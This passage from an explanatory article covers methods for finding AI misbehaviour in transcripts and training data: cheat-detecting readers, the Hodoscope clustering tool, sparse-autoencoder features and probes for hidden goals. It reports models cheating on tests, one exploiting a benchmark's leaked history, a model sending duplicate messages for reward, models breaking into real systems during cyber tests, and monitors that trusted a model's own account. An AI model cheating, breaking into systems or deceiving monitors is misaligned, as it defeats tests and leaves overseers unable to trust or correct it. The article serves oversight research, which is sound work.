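| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.7% | 92.6% |

The examples helped the two weakest models but made the strongest one worse. At a 5 percent false alarm rate on honest transcripts, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have anchored it on particular kinds of cheating. Even the general instructions mentioned cheating, so the experiment did not test simply asking whether anything was strange. The drop is still a reason to run an open-ended reader separately from one given a list of known faults.

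Developers can ask the trained model open-ended questions. For Opus 4, Anthropic used methods from its earlier research on auditing models for hidden objectives, such as writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it. Early versions claimed goals ranging from spreading internet memes to ending human civilization, while the final version usually stated harmless ones. Anthropic found no coherent hidden goals and described some of the odd answers as one-off inventions. Such answers are leads to check against the model's behavior, because the model may have made them up.

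### Grouping transcripts to find new patterns

Software can also look for unusual patterns without deciding which ones are bad. Zhong and colleagues built a tool, Hodoscope, that compares the actions of different models, or of one model on different tasks:

1. A language model describes each action in two short lines, leaving out details such as file names.
2. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and places them on a map, so that similar actions are close together.
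3. For each point on the map, the tool calculates how much more often one group acts that way than the others:

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

4. A person looks at the areas where the difference is largest and reads a few of the actions there.

With this guidance, a reader would find the first clear case of cheating after reading an average of 1, 3 and 4 actions on the same three tests, compared with 6, 29 and 91 when reading at random. Describing and mapping 11,855 actions cost about $35, far less than paying someone to read them all.

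Hodoscope also helped researchers find a previously unreported fault in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that its creators have removed from a project. The tool showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked through the project's history unusually often. The researchers read some of those actions and found that the removed code could still be copied from the history. After the maintainers deleted the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent, and four other models lost more than 12 points each.

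The comparison worked because MiniMax-M2.5 used the shortcut more than the other models. If every model had used it equally often, the difference would have been close to zero, just as a preference label doesn't reveal an insult that appears in both answers. A developer can reduce this problem by including an older model in the comparison. But a behavior that appears in only one or two transcripts may not form a visible group, so this method is poorly suited to rare failures.

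Grouping can also lead people to a behavior that the software wasn't measuring. Yan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features of the Diplomacy transcripts that changed during training. One feature showed that the model was sending duplicate messages, which made sense because each message earned a reward of 0.02. When the researchers looked at the transcripts, they were surprised to find the model had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

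In the same project, a comparison of a successful run with a failed one showed that only the successful model learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. This difference appeared in batch 6 of 25, three batches before the rewards diverged. A reader would struggle to spot the missing command in a single transcript, because people tend to notice what is there more easily than what is missing. But the researchers knew which run had failed and did not test the method on training in progress.

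A description of a pattern can sound useful but help little. Three experts rated 90 percent of the summarizing models' hypotheses about the Diplomacy player as helpful. The researchers then tested whether each hypothesis helped other models tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Only 3 of the 14 helped significantly, compared with 26 of 29 hypotheses that combined related features from the sparse autoencoder. The test's short excerpts put descriptions of long-term strategy at a disadvantage.

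A further test with 32 people had similarly mixed results. A hypothesis about the player speaking like an emperor raised their accuracy by 35 percentage points, but one about foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. Anyone who receives a model's report of a strange pattern therefore needs to see the transcripts behind it.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) extends the search to the training data. Its method calculates how closely each change in a model's behavior matches each training example, then groups the matches. Without knowing in advance what to look for, the researchers found groups related to longer answers, changes in formatting and contaminated examples. This could help a developer trace an odd behavior to its source. OpenAI took months to do that with the goblins.

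A search can only find incidents in the transcripts it covers. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three of them in its first scan, which covered about 141,000 transcripts that it thought could have involved internet access. The scan left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and the set contained the fourth incident, from January.

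Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent, for Claude to review. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review that many. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. It could find them because Anthropic now knew what to look for. Anthropic had not learned from its testing before release that the models might behave this badly. It also found that some of its automated monitors would have missed one of the incidents because they accepted the model's account of what it was doing.

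### Stop authority for whoever reads

A report from any of these readers can still sit in someone's inbox for days. The Andon cord that Ziegler and colleagues proposed would let a reader stop training immediately, before explaining the problem.

Anthropic introduced a milder version for Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, it kept the first deployable version out of internal tools that let the model act on its own, such as Claude Code, and gave access only to a small group of testers. Staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen kinds of tests. Research leaders reviewed the teams' recommendation before lifting the block. Earlier models had gone to employees as soon as a version seemed ready.

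A hold like this keeps the model out of use until someone approves it, whereas a cord lets training continue until someone pulls it. A tester with doubts therefore doesn't have to persuade colleagues to interrupt a launch that has already begun. But the leaders can overrule the tester, and this hold didn't apply to training.

The testers recommended going ahead, and the most concerning behaviors appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic explained that many of the worst behaviors were rare and showed up in long tasks that the tests didn't reproduce well. It added that limiting access to a few people also limited the variety of situations, and that the short deadline encouraged the testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

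A day of testing could have caught little of what later monitoring found. Clearly dishonest behavior appeared in fewer than one in 500,000 completions from earlier versions of the model, so testers who examined 10,000 completions from the same mix of tasks would have had at most a 2 percent chance of seeing a single case. Anthropic plans to repeat the hold for future models with more realistic tests, and its risk update for Mythos Preview lists wider monitoring of internal use as a goal.

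A model reader could also have the authority to pause training, but not for every flag. The summarizing tool flagged attempts by Mythos Preview to gain extra access in about 0.2 percent of training episodes, or about 20 in every 10,000. As with annotators, it would be more practical to pause training only when a batch produced an unusual number of flags, such as 60 in 10,000 episodes.

Human readers could have broader authority because they would use it less often. Someone who reads 50 answers at each checkpoint could stop the run at most 20 times, even if they objected to every sample. The reading also has to keep pace with the training. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, when it was too late to stop the training run because the model involved was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had long since released.
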